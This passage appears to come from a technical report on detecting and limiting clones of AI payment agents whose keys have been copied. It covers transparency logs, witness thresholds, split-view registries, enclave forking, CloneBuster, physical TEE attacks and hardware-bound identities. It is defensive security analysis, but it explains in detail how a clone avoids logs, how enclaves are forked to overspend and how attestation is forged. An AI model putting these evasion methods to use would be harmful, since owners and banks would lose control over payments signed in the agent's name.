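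Only the original can tell which events it wrote, so it has to read its own log regularly and look for unfamiliar ones. If it does so after every checkpoint, it should find the clone's event within about five minutes. The bank statement in the earlier example provided the same kind of evidence, but only about one bank. A retired agent no longer reads its log, and malware on the original's machine could suppress the alarm, so the firm would do better to run the check on a separate computer with its own list of genuine orders.

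Memory seals can also reveal a clone. At the start of a session, the agent computes the digest of its memory and compares it with the latest seal. As with AgentDID's conversation digests, a clone passes this check until the original seals a newer memory. After that, the clone can ignore the mismatch or seal its own memory with the copied key. If it seals its own memory, the original will find a mismatch at its next session even though nobody has tampered with its files.

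A clone can avoid leaving a trace in the log by signing a loan agreement and sending it straight to the second bank, which finds the signature valid. The bank can prevent this by refusing any agreement without an inclusion proof and a countersigned checkpoint. The clone must then either give up the loan or leave an event in the log for the original to find. The bank should also delay payment so that the original has time to find the event.

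According to the 1F916 Protocol Project, the window in which a thief can use a stolen key before it is revoked "cannot be closed, only bounded."

Another Internet-Draft, *AGTP Transparency Log* (2026), also adapts Certificate Transparency to agents and by default gives each platform its own log. An owner who watches only the log of the platform they use could miss a clone that registers events on another platform.

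### Verdicts and defects

A verifier can download an agent's record, called a dossier, and check it offline. The checking software returns one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Witnessed | All proofs hold, and a witness whose key the verifier already had confirms that the log continues an earlier one |
| Consistent-unwitnessed | All proofs hold under a registry key the verifier already had, but there is no such confirmation |
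| Unanchored | All proofs hold, but every key came from the dossier itself |
| Diverged | A proof fails, a key is wrong, a witness refused the checkpoint, or a witness has a different root |

A log that contains a clone's events can still get the best verdict, "witnessed".

The first version of the draft from the 1F916 Protocol Project had no "unanchored" verdict. Two independent reviewers then examined the software within one day, one by reading it and the other by running it. Each found a case in which the software checked a signature with a key taken from the dossier under test. A forger could generate a new key pair, sign an invented history, and enclose the public key, and the signatures would pass the check. The project later found the same mistake in how the software checked the registry's signature on the dossier in its documented default mode.

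Reviewers also found three faults in how the software handled witnesses. First, a witness that was new or had lost its stored data had no earlier root to compare with the current one. Its countersignature showed only that the registry had signed the current root, so a registry that had rewritten the log could get the same countersignature. Second, when a witness refused a checkpoint, its record of the refusal looked so much like a countersignature that software could count it as support. Third, a witness could check the registry's signature with a key that the registry had sent in the same reply. The current version forbids all three.

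The last fault was in the arithmetic. The software worked through the tree by repeatedly halving the number of events, using an operation that some programming languages limit to 32 bits. It therefore treated a log of $2^{32} + 1$ events as if it had one event. The loop ended before linking the old root to the new tree, so the software accepted forged proofs that took almost no effort to make.

Reviewers found these mistakes quickly and the project published them, which is a good sign. But no outsider had yet rebuilt the checking software from the specification. Under the project's rules, version 0.1 is complete only after two outsiders have done so and got identical verdicts.

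### Witnesses that sign only one version

Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI), a system for managing identifiers and their keys, uses stricter witnesses. Under Trust over IP's *KERI specification* (2026), the owner of an identifier names its witnesses in the first event of the identifier's log. Each event has a sequence number and a digest of the previous event. Many events record key changes, but some can carry a digest of other data, such as a payment order.

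A witness checks each event's signature and its place in the chain. It then signs a receipt for the first valid version it sees at each number and refuses any other. Trust over IP sums up the rule as "first seen, always seen, never unseen." (An owner who committed to reserve keys in advance can override some of a thief's events, which matters for recovery.)

If a KERI witness has signed the clone's event 101, it won't sign the original's. It normally discards the second version, even though the two versions together prove a conflict. To keep this evidence, the owner can run an extra program, called a juror, that stores conflicting versions.

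### How many receipts are enough

One witness isn't enough because it might fail or cooperate with the thief. Suppose there are $n$ witnesses, of which up to $f$ are faulty and may sign anything, and the bank accepts an event only with receipts from $t$ witnesses.

Could the original's event 101 and the clone's event 101 both pass? They would need $2t$ receipts in total. With only $n$ witnesses available, at least $2t - n$ of them must have signed both versions. An honest witness never does that, so all of these witnesses must be faulty. Both events therefore can't pass if

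$$2t - n > f.$$

With five witnesses, one of them faulty, three receipts are too few because two groups of three may share only one witness ($2 \times 3 - 5 = 1$), and that witness may be the faulty one. If witnesses A, B and E sign the original's event and C, D and E sign the clone's, both events pass even though only E has broken the rule.

Four receipts are enough. Any two groups of four witnesses out of five have at least $2 \times 4 - 5 = 3$ members in common, and at most one of those three is faulty.

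Requiring receipts from a simple majority of witnesses can fail if a clone reaches some honest witnesses before the original does. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *KID0010*, an older design note for KERI, explains that the honest witnesses always form a majority among $2f + 1$ witnesses, where at most $f$ are faulty. That majority is enough if all the honest witnesses receive the same event. But with three witnesses and two receipts required, one honest witness might see the original's event, the other might see the clone's, and the faulty witness could sign both, so each event would get two receipts.

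The owner also wants the system to keep working when $f$ witnesses don't answer, which requires $t \le n - f$. Both conditions can hold only if $n$ is at least $3f + 1$. For example, requiring receipts from three of four witnesses protects against one faulty witness, since $2 \times 3 - 4 = 2$.

Under the rule, at most one version can pass, but sometimes neither does. Suppose all five witnesses are honest, but two receive the clone's event first and three receive the original's first. Neither version can get four receipts, so the agent can't continue until its owner resolves the conflict. For payments, this is usually better than accepting both orders, but a thief may cause a conflict just to stop the agent.

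### When the clone gets there first

If the clone collects four receipts before the original signs its own event 101, the bank accepts the clone's event. The witnesses have prevented two conflicting histories from both being accepted, but the accepted history is the thief's.

The original finds out at its next event, when the witnesses refuse it. This can be much sooner than with a hash chain alone, because the original doesn't have to return to the bank that the clone used. The average delay is still $1/r$, but $r$ is now the rate at which the original contacts its witnesses, whichever bank the order is for.

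Trust over IP says that witnesses who accept every correctly signed event add no protection against a thief with the current signing key. It suggests that each witness also ask for its own second secret, so that a thief would have to steal enough of these secrets to reach the witness threshold. An exact clone may already have them if the agent keeps them among its files, so the owner has to store them elsewhere.

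An owner can also create a conflict by mistake. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Q and A Security*, KERI doesn't protect an owner who publishes a second history with the same keys without checking it against the first, and others stop trusting an identifier once they detect two versions of its history. The KERI specification, however, lets a verifier keep relying on the version it saw first. An agent restored from an old backup could easily produce a second history unless it first fetches the latest events from its witnesses.

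### Witnesses chosen at random

An attacker who knows the witnesses in advance can concentrate attacks on them. *Distributed Detection of Node Replication Attacks in Sensor Networks* (Parno, Perrig and Gligor, 2005) studies this problem for cheap wireless sensors scattered over a wide area. Someone who captures one sensor can read its keys, load them onto any number of others, and add these copies to the network.

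In one scheme for sensor networks, each sensor signs a statement of its location. Its neighbours check that the location is plausible and forward the statement to witnesses elsewhere in the network. A sensor can't be in two places, so a witness that receives two locations for the same identity has proof of a copy. The witness sends both statements to the whole network, and the other sensors stop communicating with the original and all its copies.

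If a fixed formula picks the witnesses for each identity, the attacker can calculate who they are, capture them or jam their messages, and then add as many copies as it likes. Parno and colleagues therefore have the neighbours pick witnesses at random, so nobody knows in advance which ones will receive a statement. However, the witnesses picked for two copies may not overlap, in which case no witness sees both statements.

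Suppose each statement reaches $w$ of the $n$ sensors. Any witness to the second statement is also a witness to the first with probability $w/n$. The chance that none of the $w$ witnesses to the second statement has seen the first is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{w}{n}\right)^w \approx e^{-w^2/n}.$$

In a network of 10,000 sensors with 100 witnesses per statement, the chance of missing the copy is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. With 173 witnesses, it falls to 5%. Few witnesses are needed because the number grows only with the square root of the size of the network.

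More copies make detection easier. An original and two copies form three pairs that could conflict, so if each of the three has 100 witnesses, the chance of detecting no conflict is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%.

Storing about 100 statements for this scheme took nearly 91% of the memory of a common sensor in 2005. Parno and colleagues also describe a less demanding method, in which sensors that relay a statement keep a copy of it. Each statement then leaves a trail across the network, and the trails of two conflicting statements may cross. In their simulations, five trails from each location gave a 95% chance of a crossing. A later paper, *Localized Multicast*, reports a much higher chance of detection than earlier distributed methods while using fewer resources.

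An AI agent's owner can move it at any time, so banks would have to compare orders instead of locations. They could send the number and digest of each order to randomly chosen witnesses. With 100 possible witnesses, 17 per order would keep the chance of missing a conflicting pair below 5%. If the banks drew new witnesses for every order, each further conflicting pair would give them another chance to detect the clone. The banks have to choose the witnesses themselves, because a clone would pick witnesses that the original never uses.

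The memory problem no longer applies, but Parno and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls a limited share of the network and can't easily create new identities. That assumption doesn't fit the internet well, because a thief could start thousands of programs that offer to act as witnesses. Someone therefore has to decide which programs to accept.

### When each side sees a different log

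The original's search for unfamiliar events depends on seeing the same log as the bank. A dishonest registry could create a split view by showing the bank a log with the clone's order 101 and showing the original a log without it.

SUNDR, a network file system from 2004, was an early attempt to limit such deception. It lets people share files on a server they don't trust. Users sign each change together with a summary of the changes they have seen. The server can't forge a change, but it can hide one user's change from another. From then on, it can't show either user the other's later changes without being caught, because the signed summaries would conflict. This property is called fork consistency.

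A dishonest registry is in the same position. Suppose the log has 100 events and root 40. The registry then shows the bank a version with the clone's event added, which has root 27, and shows the original a version with the original's event added, which has root 61. The next day it adds more events to both versions. The bank receives a valid consistency proof from 27 and the original receives one from 61, so neither sees anything wrong. But the registry can't merge the two versions, since no new root can have valid proofs from both 27 and 61. It has to keep them separate for as long as the bank and the original keep checking.

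The deception lasts until the two sides compare checkpoints. Two signed checkpoints that each cover 101 events but have different roots prove that the registry showed two logs, and anyone who has both can verify this. "Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)" suggests a machine that updates one shared file every few seconds. If two users both see its latest update, they know that the server didn't show them different histories before then.

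Witnesses can make this comparison for everyone. If the bank and the original both require a countersignature from the same honest witness, the registry can't maintain two versions, because that witness will confirm only one. If they rely on different witnesses, the registry can show each witness a different version. A witness that starts work after the split has no earlier root to check against, so the 1F916 Protocol Project no longer counts a first countersignature as confirmation.

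In KERI, the agent's owner chooses the witnesses, so a bank may not want to rely on them. The bank can appoint its own watchers, which are programs that collect copies of event logs from many places. According to Trust over IP, someone who controls both the agent's keys and enough of its witnesses could still deceive the bank by cutting it off from every observer that has seen the other version of the log. Consulting more watchers makes this harder.

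### Delay, availability and privacy

The 1F916 Protocol Project's registry issues a checkpoint every five minutes, and its witnesses also run every five minutes. A bank that waits for a countersigned checkpoint may wait up to ten minutes, or about five on average if the two timers are independent. This delay hardly matters for a supplier's invoice, but it rules out purchases that must go through at once. In KERI, the agent contacts its witnesses as soon as it signs an event, rather than at fixed intervals. With $n$ witnesses, giving each one a copy of all the receipts takes at most $2n$ exchanges per event, or ten with five witnesses.

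Stricter thresholds also make it more likely that too few witnesses are online to meet them. Suppose each witness is online 99% of the time and failures are independent.

| Witnesses | Receipts required | Safe with one faulty witness? | Time per year with too few witnesses online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | No | 2.6 hours |
| 4 | 3 | Yes | 5.2 hours |
| 5 | 3 | No | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 4 | Yes | 8.6 hours |
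| 7 | 5 | Yes, and with two | 18 minutes |

Adding a fifth witness to four makes things slightly worse if the bank then requires four receipts, but using seven improves both safety and availability. This assumes that witnesses fail independently, which is optimistic. If all seven run at the same cloud provider, one failure there could stop them all.

A public log depends on its registry in the same way, since the registry can refuse to add an event. The 1F916 Protocol Project acknowledges that nothing can prevent this, but it recommends that the registry sign a receipt for every event it accepts. If an accepted event never appears in the log, the agent can publish the receipt as proof that the registry accepted it.

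Outsiders can also learn about the agent's business from its log. The 1F916 Protocol Project's registry stores only digests of an agent's memory, but it must give checkpoints and proofs to anyone who asks. A competitor could count the firm's events and see when it is busiest, even if a random value in each order hides the order's text. The agent could use a separate identifier and log for each bank to make its activities harder to link. But a clone that approached a new bank could then create its own identifier, and the original wouldn't know which log to watch.

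## Can hardware stop a key from being copied?

Sequence numbers, ratchets and witnesses reveal a clone only after someone has made it. A firm might prefer a private key that nobody can copy, and makers of security hardware offer something close to that. Hardware could protect an agent's key in three separate ways:

- The key can't leave the device.
- Only approved code can use the key.
- Only one current instance of the agent can use the key.

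An exact clone needs its own copy of the key, so an agent can't be cloned exactly if its key can't leave the device. But the bank and the firm lose just as much money if a second instance gets the original's device to sign for it.

| Where the key is | Can it leave? | Can only approved code use it? | Can only one current instance use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file | Yes | No | No |
| Security chip | No | Usually not | No |
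| Trusted execution environment | No | Yes | No |
| Trusted execution environment with an outside record of the latest state | No | Yes | Yes, if every action waits for that record |

These answers assume that nobody breaks the hardware itself.

### A key locked in a chip

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security processor found in most modern PCs. A hardware security module (HSM) does a similar job for many keys, and is used in bank and cloud data centres. Both can generate a private key internally and block its export. To sign order 101, the payment agent sends the order's digest to the TPM and gets a signature back. On such a machine, the infostealer that Hudson Rock described would still find the agent's memory, but no private key that works on another machine.

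An intruder who controls the machine doesn't need to steal the key, because they can have the TPM sign the digest of their own order. In *Agent Identity Registry System*, a proposal for registering agents by their hardware, Drake (2026) warns that a compromised agent or host can still use its protected key to act as the same identity. A TPM would prevent an agent from giving away its signing key the way METR's agent gave away its API key, but an attacker might still persuade the agent to sign a payment.

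The TPM limits how long an intruder can use the key, since they can't sign anything new after losing access to the machine. They could have the TPM sign fifty orders in advance, but the bank can make those orders useless by sending a fresh random number that the next order must include.

Copying only the agent's memory can also produce a second working instance. Suppose someone starts a second copy of the agent on the same machine, using its memory from just after order 100. Each copy then requests a signature for its own order 101, and the same TPM signs both. The second copy could also run on the thief's machine if malware on the original machine passes the copy's requests to the TPM. With a cloud HSM, the thief may not need malware, because the HSM accepts requests over the network from anyone with the right login, and that login may be among the agent's files.

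A counter inside the chip can make a clone harder to detect. If the chip numbers each signature itself, the clone's order might get number 101 and the original's 102. The bank sees the numbers rise as expected and raises no alarm. A hash chain would still expose the conflict.

### Attestation and sealed storage

A trusted execution environment protects the whole program as well as the key. The processor encrypts the program's memory and keeps out other software, including the operating system. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this separates three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, the processor's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. Intel SGX protects a single program, called an enclave, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine.

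The firm could give the payment agent its key like this:

1. A cloud machine loads the agent's program into an enclave, and the processor computes a digest of the loaded code.
2. The machine signs the digest with an attestation key that the processor's maker vouches for.
3. The firm checks the signature and compares the digest with that of the program it built.
4. The firm sends the agent's private key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

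An intruder who controls the operating system can't read a key held in an enclave or replace the enclave's program. But *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, points out that attestation shows which code the machine loaded, not whether that code is correct. Approved code can also make a bad decision. For example, if a forged invoice misleads the language model, the enclave will still sign the payment.

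The enclave loses its memory when the machine restarts, so it saves its state to disk in encrypted form, which is called sealed storage. In SGX, the encryption key depends on the processor and on the enclave's identity, which is either the digest of its code or the name of its developer. A thief who copies the sealed file to another machine can't open it there.

SGX also stops anyone from copying a running enclave, since the processor won't load one enclave's encrypted memory into another. By contrast, a snapshot of an ordinary virtual machine copies its running memory. But SGX doesn't limit how many enclaves with the same code the operating system can start on one machine. These enclaves all have the same identity and can open the same sealed file, and Intel acknowledges that SGX has no mechanism to tell them apart.

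### Two enclaves from one sealed file

*No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023) describes an enclave as a function $F$ that computes the next state from the current state $S$ and an input $I$. Here the state is the payment agent's remaining budget for the month, 1,000 euros, and the firm's program refuses any payment that exceeds it. Three invoices arrive, for 400, 500 and 300 euros.

One enclave handles them in order:

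$S_1 = F(S_0, I_1)$: $1000 - 400 = 600$

$S_2 = F(S_1, I_2)$: $600 - 500 = 100$

$I_3$: refused, because 300 is more than 100.

An attacker who controls the operating system can instead start two enclaves from the same sealed file. The first gets the invoices for 400 and 500 euros and ends with 100. The second gets only the invoice for 300:

$S'_3 = F(S_0, I_3)$: $1000 - 300 = 700$

The agent has now paid 1,200 euros from a budget of 1,000, even though each enclave ran the approved code and the key never left the processor.

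The attacker can get the same result with one enclave by reusing an old file. They save a copy of the file that says 1,000, let the enclave pay the first two invoices, then restart it and give it the saved copy. The file opens normally because the encryption shows only that the enclave wrote it, not that it is the latest version. The same attack defeats a password manager that allows only a few guesses, since each restart with the old file resets the count of guesses.

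Other trusted execution environments don't solve the problem of old state. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, storage lies outside the protected area and software has to encrypt it. Encryption alone can't show that a disk is up to date.

### What a monotonic counter adds

A monotonic counter is a number in hardware that can only go up. The enclave raises the counter each time it saves its state and writes the new value into the sealed file. When it next starts, it accepts the file only if the two values match. If the counter is at 102, an old file with the value 100 fails the check.

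Two enclaves that start at the same moment both pass the freshness check, because both read the latest file. An attacker therefore has to run them at the same time, between two saves, to create a fork. If the second enclave starts after the first has saved, it loads the new state and continues from there.

Briongos and Soriente demonstrated such an attack on BI-SGX, an open-source program that lets researchers analyse private data without seeing it. Earlier researchers had shown that the operating system could give BI-SGX the wrong data item, and had proposed numbering each item with a counter value to prevent this. Briongos and Soriente built this fix and then started two enclaves. If the counter was at 100 and both enclaves raised it before either read it, both would read 102 and save different items under that number. A researcher who asked for item 102 could then get either. The developers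 of BI-SGX agreed to consider cloning attacks in later versions.

A payment agent could avoid this gap if raising the counter returned the new value in the same step. Each enclave would expect 101, so the one that received 102 would have evidence of another instance and could stop before releasing its order.

Counters usually sit in flash memory, which is slow to write and wears out. If the memory survives a million writes, an agent that saves its state every second will wear it out in under twelve days, while one that saves 30 times a month could run for more than 2,000 years. Crashes are a bigger worry for a payment agent. If the enclave raises the counter and then loses power before saving, its latest file no longer matches the counter and the owner has to step in. If it saves first, an attacker can cut the power between the two steps and restart the agent from the previous file.

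*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGX has no hardware monotonic counters in the cloud, so cloud customers may not have the option of using them.

### Fourteen of 72 systems were open to cloning

Briongos and Soriente checked whether an attacker could gain anything by cloning 72 SGX applications from two public lists or by restoring their old state. They read the source code where they could and otherwise relied on the published description. Fourteen of the applications, about 20%, were vulnerable to cloning. Eleven of these had no protection against forks. The other three used monotonic counters, which stopped an attacker from restoring old state but not from cloning.

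The 2026 paper by Briongos and colleagues sorts the 14 into three groups.

| What the application does | Vulnerable applications | What an attacker gains by cloning it |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly databases kept in memory | 5 | Different users see different versions of the same data |
| Saves sealed state for later | 7 | Several valid states to choose from at the next restart |
| Mostly relays that hide who sent a request | 2 | Fewer users per instance, so each is easier to identify |

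Nine of the 14 databases were vulnerable, the worst result of any group. A payment agent is most like the seven applications that save sealed state, one of which is a key management system.

The 20% isn't an estimate of the share of commercial services at risk, since many of the 72 are research prototypes. The researchers also sometimes had to judge a design from its paper, because 58.3% had no complete open-source code. They left out projects without documentation and attacks that only stop a service. The finding does show that designers who had thought about old state could still overlook cloning.

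Eleven of the 72 avoided forks by relying on a trusted third party, which for nine of them was a blockchain or similar public ledger.

### How an enclave can notice its clone

Briongos and Soriente also built CloneBuster, which lets an enclave detect a clone on the same machine without outside help. It uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that all programs on the processor share.

1. Enclaves with the same code choose the same 16 sections of the cache. On the test machine, each section had room for 16 blocks of data in each part of the cache.
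2. Each enclave fills 12 of the 16 places with its own data.
3. It then reads the data again and again and times each reading. Data still in the cache arrives quickly. If something has pushed the data out, the reading takes longer.
4. Two clones need 24 places and have only 16, so they keep pushing out each other's data. A simple rule raises the alarm when there are too many slow readings.

An owner who runs authorised replicas can allow for them. If each section has $W$ places and the owner permits $N$ instances, each instance should fill $m$ places, where

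$$\frac{W}{N+1} < m \le \frac{W}{N}.$$

With 16 places and two permitted instances, $m = 6$ works. Two instances fill 12 places, and a third would need 18 in total.

For each setting, the researchers collected 100,000 samples with a clone running and 100,000 without. Accuracy depended on how many readings CloneBuster combined before deciding and on what else the machine was doing.

| Other work on the machine | Readings per decision | Clones missed | False alarms |
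|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9.7% | 9.0% |
| None | 256 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| None | 1,024 | Under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Video encoding | 256 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Video encoding | 1,024 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Image processing | 256 | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Image processing | 1,024 | 1.2% | 2.0% |

In a separate test with the attack on BI-SGX, CloneBuster missed 0.04% of clones and raised a false alarm in 0.15% of cases.

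These rates apply to a single decision, and CloneBuster makes many. On the test processor, 256 readings take about 31 millionths of a second. An enclave that watches for clones during one thousandth of a second therefore makes about 32 decisions. If errors are independent and the enclave stops at the first alarm, the chance of stopping for no reason is

$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{32} \approx 9\%,$$

even on an otherwise idle machine. With 1,024 readings per decision, it falls to about 1.6%. The enclave should watch only during the few steps that matter, such as between reading a counter and saving the state, which is also how Briongos and Soriente intend it to work.

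CloneBuster slowed a set of cryptographic programs by about 5% on average. It can't detect clones on other machines, and it doesn't detect old state, so an agent would also need a counter. An attacker who controls the operating system can trigger false alarms at will, which stops the agent but doesn't create a fork. The researchers believe a malicious operating system can't hide a clone, but they leave defending against one way of distorting the timing to a future version and say it is unclear whether CloneBuster catches every pattern of interruptions.

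Sealed files can't move between machines, but the firm could still send the key to a second instance by mistake. If an attacker starts the approved program on another machine and asks for the key, the new enclave passes attestation just as the first one did. To prevent this, the firm has to keep its own record of where it has sent the key and refuse the second request.

### Keeping the latest state on other machines

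An enclave without a reliable counter can use other machines to keep track of its latest state. ROTE, a research system for SGX, does this with a group of enclaves on different machines. In outline, the payment agent's enclave sends the group a new number whenever it saves its state, and waits for enough confirmations before it acts. After a restart, it gets the latest number from the group and rejects any older file. If the group also confirms each number only once, as KERI's witnesses do with events, a second instance can't get its own state 101 confirmed.

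The size of the group, $n$, follows from the same arithmetic as for witnesses. If up to $f$ members may be dishonest, which here means that someone has broken their hardware, and up to $u$ may be offline, the group needs

$$n \ge f + 2u + 1.$$

Three machines can tolerate one outage if nobody breaks an enclave. Four can tolerate one outage and one broken enclave.

The agent also has to wait for a network exchange at every save. That can slow a busy database considerably, but an AI agent often waits several seconds for its language model anyway. Outages are a bigger problem, because the agent has to stop if too few members answer.

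An attacker can clone the group itself while its owner is setting it up, by starting two groups and connecting each instance of the agent to a different one. ROTE prevents this with a trusted administrator, who gives keys to at most one enclave per machine. In a similar system, NARRATOR, each new member writes an identifier for its machine to a blockchain, and a second enclave on the same machine refuses to join when it finds the identifier there. Because both systems need another trusted party, Briongos and Soriente suggest using CloneBuster during setup instead.

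Nimble, which a team including Microsoft researchers published in 2023, offers the same kind of protection as a cloud service. Ordinary storage holds the application's data, and a few small enclaves store only the digest of its latest state. The operator can replace these enclaves one by one without losing the latest digest. The customer still needs extra machines and has to wait at every save.

Briongos and colleagues consider such systems largely impractical because trusted third parties are hard to find. This objection is weaker for a payment agent, because the bank already stores the last order number and the hash-chain value and could confirm both whenever the agent restarts. This check would protect only orders sent to that bank, not what the agent does elsewhere.

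### Physical attacks since 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use a device fitted between a machine's processor and its memory to break trusted execution environments. All three require physical access to the machine.

| Attack | Systems affected | Cost of equipment | What the researchers extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with older DDR4 memory | Under $50 | Secrets from protected memory |
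| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | About the same as WireTap | Keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP systems, including attestation keys |

The Hacker News (2025) compared the costs of Battering RAM and WireTap. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that WireTap could be carried out with second-hand electronics.

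An attestation key is more useful to a thief than one agent's key. Whoever has it can run the agent's program in ordinary memory and sign a statement that the program is running in an enclave. The firm checks the statement, finds it valid and sends the agent's private key to the thief, who can then copy it like any other file. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how the TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX attestation with meaningless contents and Intel's checks gave it the highest trust level. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker with stolen attestation keys could also run AI workloads without Nvidia's protection for graphics processors while appearing to have it.

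Neither Intel nor AMD plans to stop these attacks on existing processors. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research doesn't change the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says they are also out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigations. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the processor's memory encryption, which always gives the same result for the same data at the same address. A software update wouldn't be enough to fix this, because changing how the processor encrypts memory takes new hardware.

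How much this matters depends on who might clone the agent. A thief on the internet can't fit a device to a server, and *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centres are harder to reach, but a machine's own operator has easy access. Some blockchain networks run their programs on SGX machines owned by members of the public, and The Hacker News names Phala and Secret Network among those at risk. The operator in Otsuka and colleagues' example, who runs one identity hundreds of times, also has physical access and could get past the hardware protection for about $1,000.

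Restricting physical access to a server isn't always enough to protect its secrets. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers used software alone to extract a root secret that attestation relies on from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors.

### One identity per device

Drake instead proposes using hardware to limit how many identities one person can create. Each agent gets a permanent identifier in a central registry and a tier that shows verifiers what kind of hardware protects its key. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft (version 05, 27 October 2026) without IETF endorsement.

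| Tier | Where the key is | Can someone extract the key? | Does each identity need its own device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | TPM with a manufacturer's certificate | Very hard | Yes |
| Portable | Smart card or security token with a manufacturer's certificate | Very hard | Yes |
| Enclave | Secure enclave | Hard, if the manufacturer's attestation confirms the enclave | No |
| Virtual | Virtual TPM or protected key from a cloud provider | Depends on the provider | No |
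| Declared | Software | Yes | No |

An agent is easiest to clone exactly at the declared tier, where its key is ordinary data. Exact cloning is also possible at the enclave tier if the registrar, the company that enrols agents, has accepted the key without attestation. Drake allows this on platforms that don't offer attestation, but warns that a software key could pass the same enrolment.

To enrol a TPM, the registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate and has the chip create a signing key in answer to a fresh challenge. The registrar then computes a fingerprint from a key that the chip always derives from its built-in secret. The registry rejects the enrolment if the fingerprint already belongs to another identity, and it keeps each fingerprint reserved even after the agent has retired.

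If registrars do their job, someone who wants 100 sovereign identities has to obtain 100 certified TPMs, which makes it expensive to fill a vote with invented agents. But the number of identities doesn't show how many agents are running. A single TPM can sign for any number of programs on its machine, one identity may have several devices for backup or extra capacity, and a registered agent may not be running at all. Drake says that an identity belongs to an independently accountable actor, not to "every execution instance". An owner can permanently restrict an identity to one device, but two copies of the agent on that machine could still share it. A service that wants to count votes fairly should count one vote per identity, however many instances send votes.

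The registrar also has to be honest. A dishonest one can label software keys as hardware keys and invent fingerprints for them, and the registry's check for duplicates won't detect this.

An agent can replace its software key with one held in a TPM. Both keys must sign the change, and the registry then permanently disables the software key, which shuts out any clone that has only the old key file. But a thief with the copied key and their own TPM can also produce both signatures, so if the thief upgrades first, the original agent is shut out instead.

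Drake's claims have become more careful. In the May 2026 version, Drake wrote that the hardware's certified key "cannot be extracted, cloned, or transferred", and applied this claim to secure enclaves and virtual TPMs too. In version 05, Drake makes separate claims for each tier.

### Keys made of quantum states

The proof that a verifier can't tell a clone from the original doesn't cover keys stored in quantum states, because nobody can exactly copy an unknown quantum state.

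A quantum bit can be 0, 1 or a combination of both, written $\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(|0\rangle + |1\rangle)$ for an equal mix. Measuring it gives 0 or 1 and destroys the combination, so nobody can read the state and write it down. A copying machine that avoids measurement fails as well. Suppose it copies 0 and 1 correctly:

$$|0\rangle \to |00\rangle, \qquad |1\rangle \to |11\rangle.$$

Quantum operations are linear, which means that the machine acts on each part of a combination separately. It therefore turns the equal mix into

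$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(|00\rangle + |11\rangle).$$

Two real copies of the equal mix would be

$$\frac{1}{2}(|00\rangle + |01\rangle + |10\rangle + |11\rangle).$$

Measuring two real copies gives different results half the time, but the machine's two outputs always match. So no machine can copy every quantum state, a result called the no-cloning theorem.

In 2016, Ben-David and Sattath proposed quantum tokens for signatures. The firm would keep an ordinary private key offline and use it to make tokens, each of which is used up after signing one document. It might give the payment agent 30 tokens for the month. A thief could steal a token but not copy it, so the agent would have one fewer. The bank could check the signatures with an ordinary computer, because they are ordinary data.

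The firm could still sign two conflicting orders with its own private key. One-shot signatures, which Amos, Georgiou, Kiayias and Zhandry defined in 2020, would prevent this because nobody, including the key's creator, can sign two different messages with the same one-shot key. If each order also named the public key for the next, the agent's history couldn't fork, even without a witness or a trusted processor.

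The 2020 security proof relied on an idealised black box, and researchers later found a serious error in the proof. Shmueli and Zhandry published a new construction with a proof in 2025. Their proof assumes that a certain lattice problem is hard even for quantum computers and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a way to scramble a program so that people can run it without learning how it works, and known methods are far too slow for practical use.

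To use a quantum key that can't be copied, the agent would need an error-corrected quantum computer to create the key and sign with it, and a quantum memory to preserve the key until then, possibly for weeks if the firm pays its suppliers once a month. Today's machines can't do either at the necessary scale. Even with this hardware, an intruder who controls the agent could use the key to sign a bad order first, and the original agent couldn't then sign its own order under the same order number. The owner also couldn't keep a backup of the key, since a backup is a copy.

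## How can the damage from an undetected copy be limited?

Most agents will probably keep their keys in ordinary files for some time, so a firm has to plan for a clone that nobody has noticed. The firm can restrict what anyone holding the agent's files can do. These restrictions also apply to the original, because no one can tell the two apart, and much of their downside comes from limiting the original's work.

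### Credentials that expire

A short-lived credential expires by itself, perhaps after an hour, whereas a stolen password works until someone changes it. The agent keeps fetching new credentials as the old ones expire. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends such credentials for AI agents. This Internet-Draft treats an agent as a workload, a running program that has to prove its identity to other programs. Companies already have tools for this, so the draft proposes no new protocol. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor, which gives it more standing than the individual drafts described earlier, though it isn't a standard.

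The draft's main example of such a tool is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). In outline, it works like this:

1. The firm starts the payment agent on a server.
2. A separate program collects facts about the agent and its surroundings, such as which machine it runs on and which system started it, and compares them with the firm's rules.
3. If they match, the program issues a credential with an expiry time and a fresh key pair.
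4. Before the credential expires, the program repeats the check and issues a new credential with a new key pair.

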